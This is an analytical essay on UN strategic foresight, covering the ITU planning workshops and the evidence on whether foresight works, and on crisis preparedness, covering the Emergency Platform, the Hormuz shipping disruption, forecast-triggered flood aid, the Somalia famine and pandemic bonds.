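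The first workshop, for 20 to 30 ITU staff, took place on 26 August 2025 and began with horizon scanning. Participants had already received a survey listing developments that might affect the ITU over the next ten years. The workshop's organisers took the list from ITU publications, early drafts of the plan's background analysis and academic research. Participants rated each development for relevance, timing and likely consequences, and added 19 more.

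The Lab sorts such developments into signals, trends and drivers. A signal is a first sign of a change that could spread, such as a few schools cutting screen time. A trend is an established direction of change, such as the growing energy use of data centres. A driver is a cause of change, such as rivalry between major powers.

Staff then spent 80 minutes in groups discussing what these developments meant for the ITU. UN Futures Lab's *Workshop #2* (2025), a background paper for the next workshop, arranges the results under six themes: geopolitics, money, work, technology, society and the environment. Much of this would have been familiar to anyone who followed the news, such as the concerns that AI will change jobs and that rivalry between governments makes agreement harder. Participants also identified two "wild cards" (unlikely events with large effects): the collapse of the UN, and a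 solar flare that disrupts digital infrastructure worldwide. The paper gives no probability for either.

The most useful point was probably some participants' warning that too much attention to AI could crowd out work on connectivity, radio spectrum and cybersecurity. The warning concerned a choice the ITU had to make, and staff who manage radio spectrum know more about that choice than outside experts do.

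In the afternoon, staff used the Futures Triangle to sort what they had found into three groups: hopes that draw an organisation towards a different future, pressures already changing it, and habits or structures holding it back. In the last group, they listed slow decisions, a fear of risk, departments that work in isolation and the possibility that some governments do not follow the rules on contributions. They also thought that experts who move between national delegations and ITU jobs raise doubts about the agency's neutrality.

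The second workshop, on 8 September, was for the group of member states drafting the plan, and the organisers expected about 60 people. It used scenarios, which planners usually build by choosing a few important uncertainties, combining them into different futures and working out what each would be like. They then test a plan against every scenario. A proposal that works in all of them is a fairly safe choice. If it works in only one, planners can change it or decide in advance what would make them abandon it.

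The ITU's groups had 80 minutes for a shorter version. They were to describe a future they wanted for the agency under different constraints, then decide what it should start, expand or stop. For example, a group that had to assume a much smaller budget might protect radio frequency coordination and give up some training projects. If groups with very different constraints all wanted to end the same reporting requirement, the ITU would have a good reason to end it.

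Another common method, three horizons, also concerns what to keep and what to replace, although the ITU's workshops did not use it. The first horizon is the present way of working, which suits the world less and less well. The third is what people hope will replace it, and small examples of it may already exist. The second consists of the experiments in between. It is hard to tell whether an experiment leads towards the third horizon or only prolongs the first. For example, software that writes the ITU's reports faster could give staff time for better work, but it could also make it easier to keep producing reports that nobody needs.

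### What entered the ITU's plan

There is no public evidence that the workshops changed the plan. ITU's *Report of the Council Working Group for Strategic and Financial Plans 2028-2031* (2026) describes the drafting of the plan from October 2024 to January 2026. It records that the second workshop took place and that a summary is available, but does not attribute any part of the plan to either workshop.

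The natural place for the findings was the situational analysis, an annex that describes the conditions in which the ITU expects to work. The ITU had a draft of the annex ready on 8 August, before the first workshop (ITU, 2025). By January 2026 eight governments had commented on a later draft and disagreed about it. The chair then proposed cutting the annex to one page containing only a chart of the agency's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Such a chart might include a few words about geopolitical rivalry or neutrality, but it would leave out the reasoning behind them.

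At the same January meeting, the group agreed to keep the ITU's two strategic goals for 2024 to 2027, universal connectivity and sustainable digital transformation. Keeping them may have been reasonable if delegates found that they made sense in every scenario. ITU's *Summary of the strategic foresight workshops* (2025) had come out a month earlier, so delegates could consult the results before they decided.

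Shared themes would not prove much either, because any telecommunications agency's plan written in 2026 is likely to mention AI and cybersecurity. The survey for the first workshop also drew on early drafts of the situational analysis, so an idea that appears in both the workshop paper and the final plan could have started in the plan. The clearest evidence would be an unusual proposal that was absent in August 2025, came up at a workshop and then appeared in the draft that the ITU's Council sent to the member states' conference, which opened on 9 November 2026.

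The workshops may also have helped in ways that don't show in the text. Delegates who had discussed a smaller budget together in September might have found it easier to agree on priorities in January. Testing this would require a record of what each delegate wanted before the workshop.

The first edition of the UN Global Risk Report uses scenarios for a different purpose, which is to help explain to the public why the dangers in its survey call for joint action. Its four scenarios run from a breakdown of international cooperation to a breakthrough. They differ mainly in how well governments cooperate, so almost everyone will prefer the same one. An official choosing between two pandemic policies would learn more from scenarios that were all plausible and differed in ways no government controls, such as how quickly a new virus spreads or how well existing vaccines work against it.

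### What reviews of foresight have found

National governments have used foresight for much longer than the UN has, especially to choose which technologies to support. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013) reviewed national programmes that had been evaluated in some way. There were few formal evaluations and only limited evidence that foresight affected innovation policy. The evaluations gave some support for using foresight to set priorities, build a shared vision and make agreement more likely.

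Japan is a rare case where researchers could check old predictions. It has regularly surveyed experts on future technologies since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. By the ninth survey, 60 to 70 per cent of the topics had come about "in one way or the other". The rate was high for health and the environment and low for transport and energy.

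These results are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the topics were easy to predict, and "one way or the other" is a generous standard. The surveys also influenced Japan's national science plans, so some technologies may have arrived because the government funded them after experts listed them. That would make the surveys useful for planning but wouldn't show that their predictions were accurate.

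South Korea offers the clearest link between foresight and a decision. A 2001 law made regular foresight exercises compulsory and required the government to use their results in science policy, much as members of the Montreal Protocol have to consider the ozone assessments. The 2008 exercise selected 200 technologies, and the government kept 90 of them as national priorities for 2008 to 2013. Officials used the list, but only a comparison with another way of choosing could show whether they chose better technologies than they would have with ordinary advice.

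Britain's national foresight programme shows why good evaluations are scarce. Officials first wanted to judge its second round by a set of indicators, but chose a less strict assessment because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object. An evaluation of the third round found that it had "directly informed national policies and programmes". Cassingena Harper notes that this judgement rested on a formal study and on evidence from stakeholders and project teams. These people know who received and read the reports, but they also have reason to remember them as important.

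In *Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies*, Cox, Swift and Rhisiart (2015) reviewed literature covering 147 foresight studies and interviewed 15 experts by telephone. The European Union's agency for safety at work commissioned the study to find out how foresight could influence policy. Foresight appeared to affect how people make policy more than the policies that result. Participants met people from other fields, understood one another's views better and became more used to thinking about the long term.

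The figure of 147 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it is the number of foresight exercises the literature discussed, whether or not anyone had measured their effects. The interviewees had commissioned, carried out or publicised foresight, and the review found little evidence from the officials who were supposed to use the results. Some of the benefits it lists, such as greater awareness of foresight and more commissions for the researchers, are only increases in interest in foresight or in the amount of it done.

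In one of the more concrete examples, an interviewee credited a 1960s study with West Germany's decision to support a European space agency instead of building its own space programme. But this is one person's account of a decision made half a century earlier, and the real cause may have been cost, diplomacy or pressure from allies.

Cox and colleagues also listed 17 factors that help foresight influence policy, including a clear question, a link to decisions already on the agenda and a client who works closely with the research team. The advice is sensible and fits the earlier research on relevance. But researchers would have to look for these factors in failed exercises as well as successful ones to know whether they make the difference.

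### Eight governments and the pandemic

The School of International Futures compared government foresight in Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for Britain's Government Office for Science. The researchers reviewed literature and interviewed people in each country. They found that policy-makers valued foresight, but that it was much harder to show that a particular piece of work had caused a change in policy.

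A study of this kind can describe how governments organise foresight and what practitioners think of it, but it cannot show that foresight works, because all eight countries were chosen for using it. The School of International Futures, which advises organisations on foresight, mentions that Singapore recovered from the 2008 financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations. Singapore also had large financial reserves, so its foresight unit may not have been the reason.

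COVID-19 provides a rough test of whether foresight systems help. The study notes that many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a key issue, but governments failed to act on the findings or keep paying attention. The United States and New Zealand, whose death rates differed widely, are both among the eight countries, so having a foresight system did not guarantee a good response. Foresight may still have helped some governments, but comparing eight countries that differed in many other ways cannot show how much.

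Five years later, Maharjan (2026) wrote in a policy brief for the UN's economic and social affairs department that most foresight units remained isolated from the core of government. This is partly because a scenario may cover decades, while officials work to yearly budgets and the next election. In 2022, the OECD found a similar gap in Finland, which other governments often treat as a model. Finnish ministries produced plenty of foresight but seldom used it when making policy.

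Maharjan recommends small teams of 6 to 15 people who work close to senior leaders and have a formal role in planning and budgets. The South Korean law suggests that a formal role makes officials use the results. The brief goes further, stating that organisations with well-integrated foresight make "demonstrably better strategic choices". The examples it gives to support its recommendations, such as Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, do not show cause and effect either.

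### Experiments on scenarios

Experiments can identify causes much better, because researchers choose at random who uses scenarios. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that management students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges when estimating uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made students' decisions depend less on how a choice was worded.

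Scenarios can also make judgement worse. Before he helped to run the forecasting tournaments, Philip Tetlock asked experts to think through detailed stories about how a country's future might unfold. The stories made many outcomes seem more likely at once. For example, an expert might give a country a 20 per cent chance of breaking up and an 80 per cent chance of staying together. After imagining several ways it could break up, she might raise the first figure to 35 per cent but leave the second unchanged, so that her probabilities add up to an impossible 115 per cent. The most open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this mistake.

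The results are compatible. Considering other futures helps people who are too sure of one, but it may lead people who already see many possibilities to take too many of them seriously. A foresight team could reduce this problem by asking participants at the end to give each future a probability, and checking that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Students in a classroom have less at stake than officials and know less about the subject, so Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals who plan long-term transport investments in a 2015 study. The professionals rated an investment more highly after considering a scenario in which it would be useful, and less highly after one in which it would not. Those who considered several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options. Scenarios can thus change expert judgement, and the choice of scenarios affects the direction of the change.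 For example, clients given four scenarios in which AI dominates would probably want more spending on AI.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people who used scenarios made choices that turned out better ten years later.

### Evidence from companies

In 2008, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed how much foresight large companies practised and how much they needed, given how fast their businesses were changing. They compared the companies' financial results in 2015. Companies whose foresight matched their needs were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200 per cent more.

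Measuring foresight first was a strength, because profits in 2015 cannot have caused a company's practices in 2008. But good management could have caused both, since a well-run company is more likely to have a foresight team and also to hire good engineers and control its costs. The differences are so large that foresight alone is unlikely to explain them. The School of International Futures writes that recent studies of companies "suggest causal links", which overstates what this design can show.

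The result is also hard to apply to the UN. A company that spots a new market can move money into it within months and later judge the decision by its profits. The ITU needs its member states to agree before it can change its goals, and it has no comparable measure of success.

### What would count as failure

Foresight practitioners often respond to doubts about their accuracy by saying that they want participants to question their assumptions and prepare for more than one future, and that they do not try to predict. This is a reasonable aim, since a hospital's plan for a long power cut is useful even if the power never fails.

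The same defence can also protect bad work. If a scenario comes true, its writers can point to it as foresight, and if it does not, they can reply that it was never a prediction. An exercise with enough scenarios will nearly always include something that resembles what happened. For the claim about learning to mean anything, organisers need to write down beforehand what they would accept as a failure:

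| Aim of the exercise | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|
| Notice change early | The scan missed important developments that published sources had already described |
| Change what participants believe | They answer the same questions in the same way before and after |
| Make a plan more robust | The new plan depends on a single future as much as the old one did |
| Improve a decision | Officials make the choice they had already written down, without having found new reasons for it |

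Judged by whether they helped governments learn and prepare, the pandemic exercises before 2020 did worse than their defenders suggest. Most failed, because governments mostly did not prepare. The exercises did name pandemics as a danger, which would count in their favour if the aim had been to predict. The people who ran them may have done everything well but lacked influence over budgets, in which case foresight teams should promise less. The UN Futures Lab's own list of risks includes the possibility that its products increase understanding without leading to action.

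Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for these tests. In one survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of corporate respondents thought foresight improved strategic decisions. But people can enjoy a workshop, meet useful colleagues and feel they learned a lot without doing anything differently afterwards.

The Lab is well placed to learn more because it helps several UN organisations with similar plans every year. If more organisations ask for help than it can serve at once, it could draw lots to decide which go first. Independent readers could then score all the plans without knowing which organisations had held workshops. They might check whether each plan lists the assumptions it depends on, sets out what to do if income falls by a fifth, and identifies work that the organisation will stop. A comparison of about a dozen plans would detect only a large effect, but the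 Lab could add more each year. The scoring would take a few readers a few days, and the first comparison could be ready before governments review the Declaration on Future Generations.

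## UN plans for global shocks, and aid released on forecasts

A plan based on foresight is of little use unless somebody provides people and money when a crisis comes. Guterres wanted governments to agree in advance on how the UN would respond to the largest crises, whatever their cause, but they gave him very little of what he asked for. Humanitarian agencies have gone much further with smaller disasters, and in some places they now release money when a flood is forecast, before it arrives.

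### How the Emergency Platform would have worked

The United Nations policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) detailed the Emergency Platform that Guterres had proposed in 2021. It describes a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's people and spreads across sectors. It identifies at least two so far this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 rise in living costs. Future ones might include the release of a biological agent, a collapse of digital networks, a major event in space or a break in the flow of goods.

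The Platform would have been a set of rules for temporarily bringing together governments, UN agencies and outside groups. It would have had no building or permanent staff. UN agencies would have listed experts in advance and signed agreements to lend them immediately.

The brief kept the word "automatically" from the 2021 proposal but left the decision to activate the Platform to the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General would first consult the President of the General Assembly, the governments and regional bodies concerned, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council. They would consider how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it affected and whether an existing body could handle it. The brief set no numerical thresholds for these criteria, so the Platform had no trigger like those astronomers use for asteroids.

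It would also have had few powers. It could not have entered a country, overruled a government or taken over the work of the Security Council or a UN agency. Participating agencies would have reported to the Secretary-General on their part of the response but remained accountable to their own governing bodies. Participants were to make clear commitments and be held to account for them, but the United Nations did not explain what would happen to any that failed to meet them. Existing budgets would have covered the initial costs.

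### What governments objected to and what they kept

Governments were favourable to the Platform at first, according to the brief, but they wanted to know what would activate it, who would belong to it and who would pay. They also warned against duplicating existing bodies. As negotiations on the Pact for the Future went on, some governments, especially in the developing world, worried that a standing authority would let a Secretary-General involve the UN in their affairs without asking them.

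The worry about duplication is reasonable for a pandemic or a famine, where WHO or the UN's humanitarian office already leads. It is much weaker for a worldwide failure of digital networks, because no comparable body exists. The concern about sovereignty has less support in the text, since the Platform could not have ordered a government to do anything. But a Secretary-General who can declare a country's crisis global has some influence over that country, and the brief's criteria were so vague that they gave governments little protection against misuse.

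Early drafts of the Pact still mentioned emergency platforms. The final version did not:

| | The 2023 proposal | Action 54 of the Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the Secretary-General | Convene a Platform when a shock is large enough | "Consider approaches" to strengthen the UN's response |
| Authority | A new standing authority from the General Assembly | Existing authorities only |
| Role of governments | Some consulted before each decision | Consulted on the approaches themselves |
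| Existing bodies | Supported, not replaced | Supported, not duplicated, with explicit respect for the UN's humanitarian coordinators |

Governments kept the idea of a complex global shock and the principle that the whole UN should respond to one. They added that an armed conflict does not in itself count as one, although its effects may spread across several sectors.

### Whether the promised procedures exist

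In the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), Guterres promised to finish "standard operating procedures" for global shocks by December 2025, but there is no public sign that he did.

The UN's tracking page, *Action 54(a)*, marks two steps as complete. Guterres's office set up an internal task team, due by April 2025, and prepared a short paper, due by June, with definitions, a list of existing mechanisms and a plan for consulting governments. The consultations were to follow in the last three months of 2025, which left very little time to consult 193 governments and complete a text by the end of that year. The page lists no finished procedures.

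In an outside review from June 2026, Ponzio and colleagues judge progress on Action 54 by four funding figures, such as grants from the Pandemic Fund, and do not discuss the procedures. The figures show whether governments are paying for emergencies, but money for existing programmes can rise or fall without any change in how the UN would organise its response to a new kind of shock.

The procedures may exist as an internal document, since they are meant for the UN's own staff. But governments, banks and shipping companies could hardly prepare to work with rules they have never seen.

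### The Strait of Hormuz

In early 2026, within months of the deadline, war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The 2023 brief had listed a break in the flow of goods as a possible shock. By 30 April the disruption to oil, gas and fertiliser supplies was "strangling the global economy", according to Guterres in *Secretary-General's remarks at Press Stakeout on the Middle East*.

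Guterres had already set up a task force in March under the head of the UN's project services office. Its named members were the UN's trade and shipping agencies and the International Chamber of Commerce, and others could join later. The task force drew on earlier UN schemes cited in its announcement, including one for inspecting cargo bound for Yemen and one that let Ukraine export grain during the war with Russia. There is no evidence that anyone used procedures developed under Action 54.

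The task force designed a system to register and check ships carrying fertiliser, with an office in Oman to help prevent attacks on them. On 24 August Guterres said everything was ready, but the system could start only if all the countries involved in the conflict accepted it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation on maritime shipping mechanism* (2026). The UN would have no power to authorise a ship's passage.

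An Emergency Platform would probably have made little difference here. Guterres brought the main organisations together within weeks without one. He had done the same in 2022, when he formed a group on food, energy and finance that the General Assembly welcomed only afterwards. A Platform might have supplied staff faster or included more companies, but it could not have secured the consent of the warring countries, which was what was missing in August.

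The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes complex global shocks as sudden catastrophes that need measures beyond states' capacities. In the Strait of Hormuz, however, a few states were able to let the ships through but had not agreed to.

### A flood forecast in Bangladesh

Humanitarian agencies usually appeal for money after a disaster, and donors may take months to send it. Under a newer approach called anticipatory action, agencies and donors agree beforehand on a forecast, a trigger, a list of actions and the money to pay for them. When the forecast crosses the trigger, the agencies can act without first appealing for money.

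One of the first large tests of releasing aid on forecasts took place in Bangladesh in July 2020. The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a UN fund that governments finance through voluntary contributions, set aside $5.2 million for three agencies, including the World Food Programme, to use along the Jamuna River. They had agreed on two thresholds, both measured at a single river gauge. Preparations would start when a long-range forecast crossed the first threshold. Aid would start when a more reliable short-range forecast crossed the second.

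| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | The agencies and the fund agree on the thresholds, the work and the budget |
| 4 July | A global model gives a chance of more than 50% of a flood so high that it occurs about once in five years, so the agencies get ready |
| 11 July | Bangladesh's flood centre forecasts that within five days the river will rise at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level, so the aid begins |
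| The following days | The World Food Programme sends 4,500 taka, about $53, to the mobile phones of 23,434 households |
| Mid-July onwards | The river peaks, and large areas stay flooded for weeks |

The forecast was right, and many families had the money before the flood peaked. Some homes were already flooded because the river had been rising since late June.

Ashley Pople and colleagues studied the results in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). They interviewed about 9,000 households by telephone roughly three months after the flood and compared those that had received the cash with similar households the scheme had failed to reach in time. Households that received the cash were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. They were also 12 per cent more likely to have moved family members to safety and 17 per cent more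 likely to have moved their animals. Three months later they were still eating somewhat better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less on bad terms.

These are good results for $53, but the researchers did not assign the money at random. Households that the scheme missed, for instance because of trouble with a mobile account, may have been worse off in ways the survey did not measure. The study also mainly compared cash with no cash. Receiving $53 one month after the flood would have helped families too, so the measured benefit may come mostly from the money and only partly from its timing.

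### Early cash against later cash

Later experiments tested timing directly by giving everyone the same help at different times. In north-eastern Nigeria, Bedru Balana and colleagues (2023) studied a trial in which some households received cash shortly before a flood and others afterwards. The early group took more precautions and invested more in their farms and businesses. The World Food Programme made a similar comparison in Nepal after floods in October 2022. Households that received money early ate better in the following weeks, but the advantage largely faded after the other group was paid.

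The Mongolian Red Cross gave herders cash and animal care kits before the worst of the winter of 2017–18. Clemens Gros and colleagues found that the aid improved the survival of some kinds of livestock but not others. The timing may partly explain this, since herders have fewer ways to use money in midwinter than in autumn, when they can buy hay.

The Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's farming agency, has reported much larger benefits, from about $2.50 to $7 for each dollar spent in its early schemes. Those figures depend on small surveys and assumptions about what an animal or a harvest is worth. The randomised trials are more reliable, and suggest that acting early helps people through the worst weeks but may not leave them better off a year later. This short-term help still matters because a month of hunger can do lasting harm to a small child.

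Governments have put little money into anticipatory action. CERF committed $124.7 million to it in 2025, up from about $120 million the year before, Ponzio and colleagues report. Over the same period, total humanitarian funding fell from $37.1 billion to $27.6 billion, against a need of $45.5 billion. CERF's commitment was less than half of 1 per cent of that total, though some other donors also fund early action. Agencies find it hard to set money aside for predicted hunger when they cannot feed everyone who is already hungry.

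### Somalia in 2010 and 2011

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows what can happen when no funding is tied to good forecasts. In August 2010, two monitoring groups, one funded by the American government and one run by the Food and Agriculture Organization, began warning that the coming rains would probably fail. The rains did fail. The groups issued dozens of bulletins and briefed donors repeatedly, and in March 2011 they warned that famine was possible if the next rains were also poor. Those rains failed too, but donors greatly increased their funding only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011.

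Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including about 133,000 among children under five. UN officials have since said that about half of the deaths occurred before the declaration.

Uncertain forecasts may excuse donors' delay in 2010, but not in May and June 2011, when the second rains had visibly failed. Another explanation for the delay is that aid could not reach the people who needed it. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south, and the World Food Programme had suspended its work there in January 2010 because of threats and demands. Aid agencies also feared prosecution under American law if al-Shabaab took any of their supplies.

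Access was a serious obstacle, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Al-Shabaab still controlled much of the south when the money arrived after the declaration, yet agencies then found ways to send cash through local traders. The United States also eased its legal threat in August 2011, which it could have done earlier.

Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a British research institute, offered a third explanation in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013). Officials who pay for early aid may be blamed if the famine never comes or if fighters steal the food, while those who wait for proof are seldom blamed. This explanation fits the timing best, because the declaration of famine changed the political risk of waiting much more than it changed conditions in Somalia. A trigger agreed in advance would reduce the problem, since officials could point to the rule if the forecast was wrong.

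Donors responded earlier when drought returned in 2017, and there was no famine. But al-Shabaab held less territory by then, so the earlier funding was probably not the only reason.

### Where to set the trigger

Every trigger will sometimes release money for a disaster that does not happen. Suppose that early aid costs 1 unit and prevents 3 units of loss if the flood comes, but achieves nothing if it does not. If the forecast is right 60 per cent of the times it crosses the trigger, the expected gain each time is:

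0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8

If acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit worth three times the cost, and *p* is the share of alarms that are right, acting breaks even when 3*p* = 1, or *p* is one third. An agency can therefore do more good by acting than by waiting even if most of its alarms are wrong, as long as more than a third are right.

It does not follow that the agency should lower its trigger until only a third of its alarms are right. Suppose that a river has 10 serious floods in 30 years and the agency can choose between three triggers:

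| Trigger | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 4 | 80% | 4 × 3 − 5 = 7 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 × 3 − 10 = 8 |
| Loose | 20 | 9 | 45% | 9 × 3 − 20 = 7 |

The loose trigger does less good than the medium one, even though 45 per cent of its alarms are right, well above one third. Moving from medium to loose adds ten alarms, of which only three are right. The ten cost 10 units and prevent losses of 9. The agency should lower the trigger only as long as at least a third of the *additional* alarms are right.

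False alarms are often less wasteful than this example assumes, because cash sent to a poor family is useful even if the river stays low. If each unit of cash is worth half a unit when no flood comes, the break-even probability falls from one third to one fifth. But false alarms can also use up money needed for the next flood, and people who have moved their animals twice for nothing may refuse a third time.

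A trigger can also fail to release money when it should. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, for the 2015–16 season. A severe drought left about 6.5 million people short of food, but the insurer's computer model estimated very little damage, so no payment was due. The model was based on a slow-ripening maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency. An agency that relies on a trigger therefore needs a way to act when a disaster is obvious but the model fails to detect it.

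### From floods to global shocks

The World Bank tried to apply the same idea to pandemics. In 2017 it launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold bonds to investors. If an outbreak met certain conditions, some of the investors' money would go to poor countries instead of being repaid. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the disease had not killed at least 20 people in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but the conditions required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak. Countries did not learn that they would receive money until April 2020, more than two months after WHO had declared an international emergency. The World Bank later closed the facility.

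The facility failed partly because its trigger measured deaths that had already happened, whereas the Bangladesh scheme relied on a forecast. New pandemics are harder to forecast than floods on the Jamuna, and investors would not have accepted a trigger based only on officials' judgement.

Rare disasters also make a trigger much harder to test. A river that floods badly every five years provides only about six examples in 30 years of records, though forecasters can also check the model against ordinary high water. Pandemics are rarer, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war.

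The case for acting early is stronger for catastrophes, because the break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking at a probability of one in a thousand. But 999 of every 1,000 such alarms would be false, and no forecaster has a long enough record to show that a stated chance of one in a thousand is not actually one in a hundred thousand. Officials would have to accept a long series of apparent mistakes without being able to check the probability that justified them.

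The aid in Bangladesh also did not depend on anyone who might have refused, since the government supported the scheme, the fund already had the money, and families were glad to receive it. Responding to a global shock often requires a government to give up something it would rather keep, such as vaccines or control of a shipping route. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand may help, because governments do not yet know whether they will be asked to give something up. But a government could still ignore the agreement later, and al-Shabaab would not have signed one.

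Preparing money and people in advance depends much less on a good forecast. The list of experts in the 2023 brief, with signed agreements to release them, needs only the cooperation of UN agencies, so the Secretary-General could arrange it within existing authorities, as Action 54 requires. Donors could add a small reserve for the Secretary-General to spend in the first week of a crisis. Both would have been useful in March 2026, whether or not the ships were allowed through.
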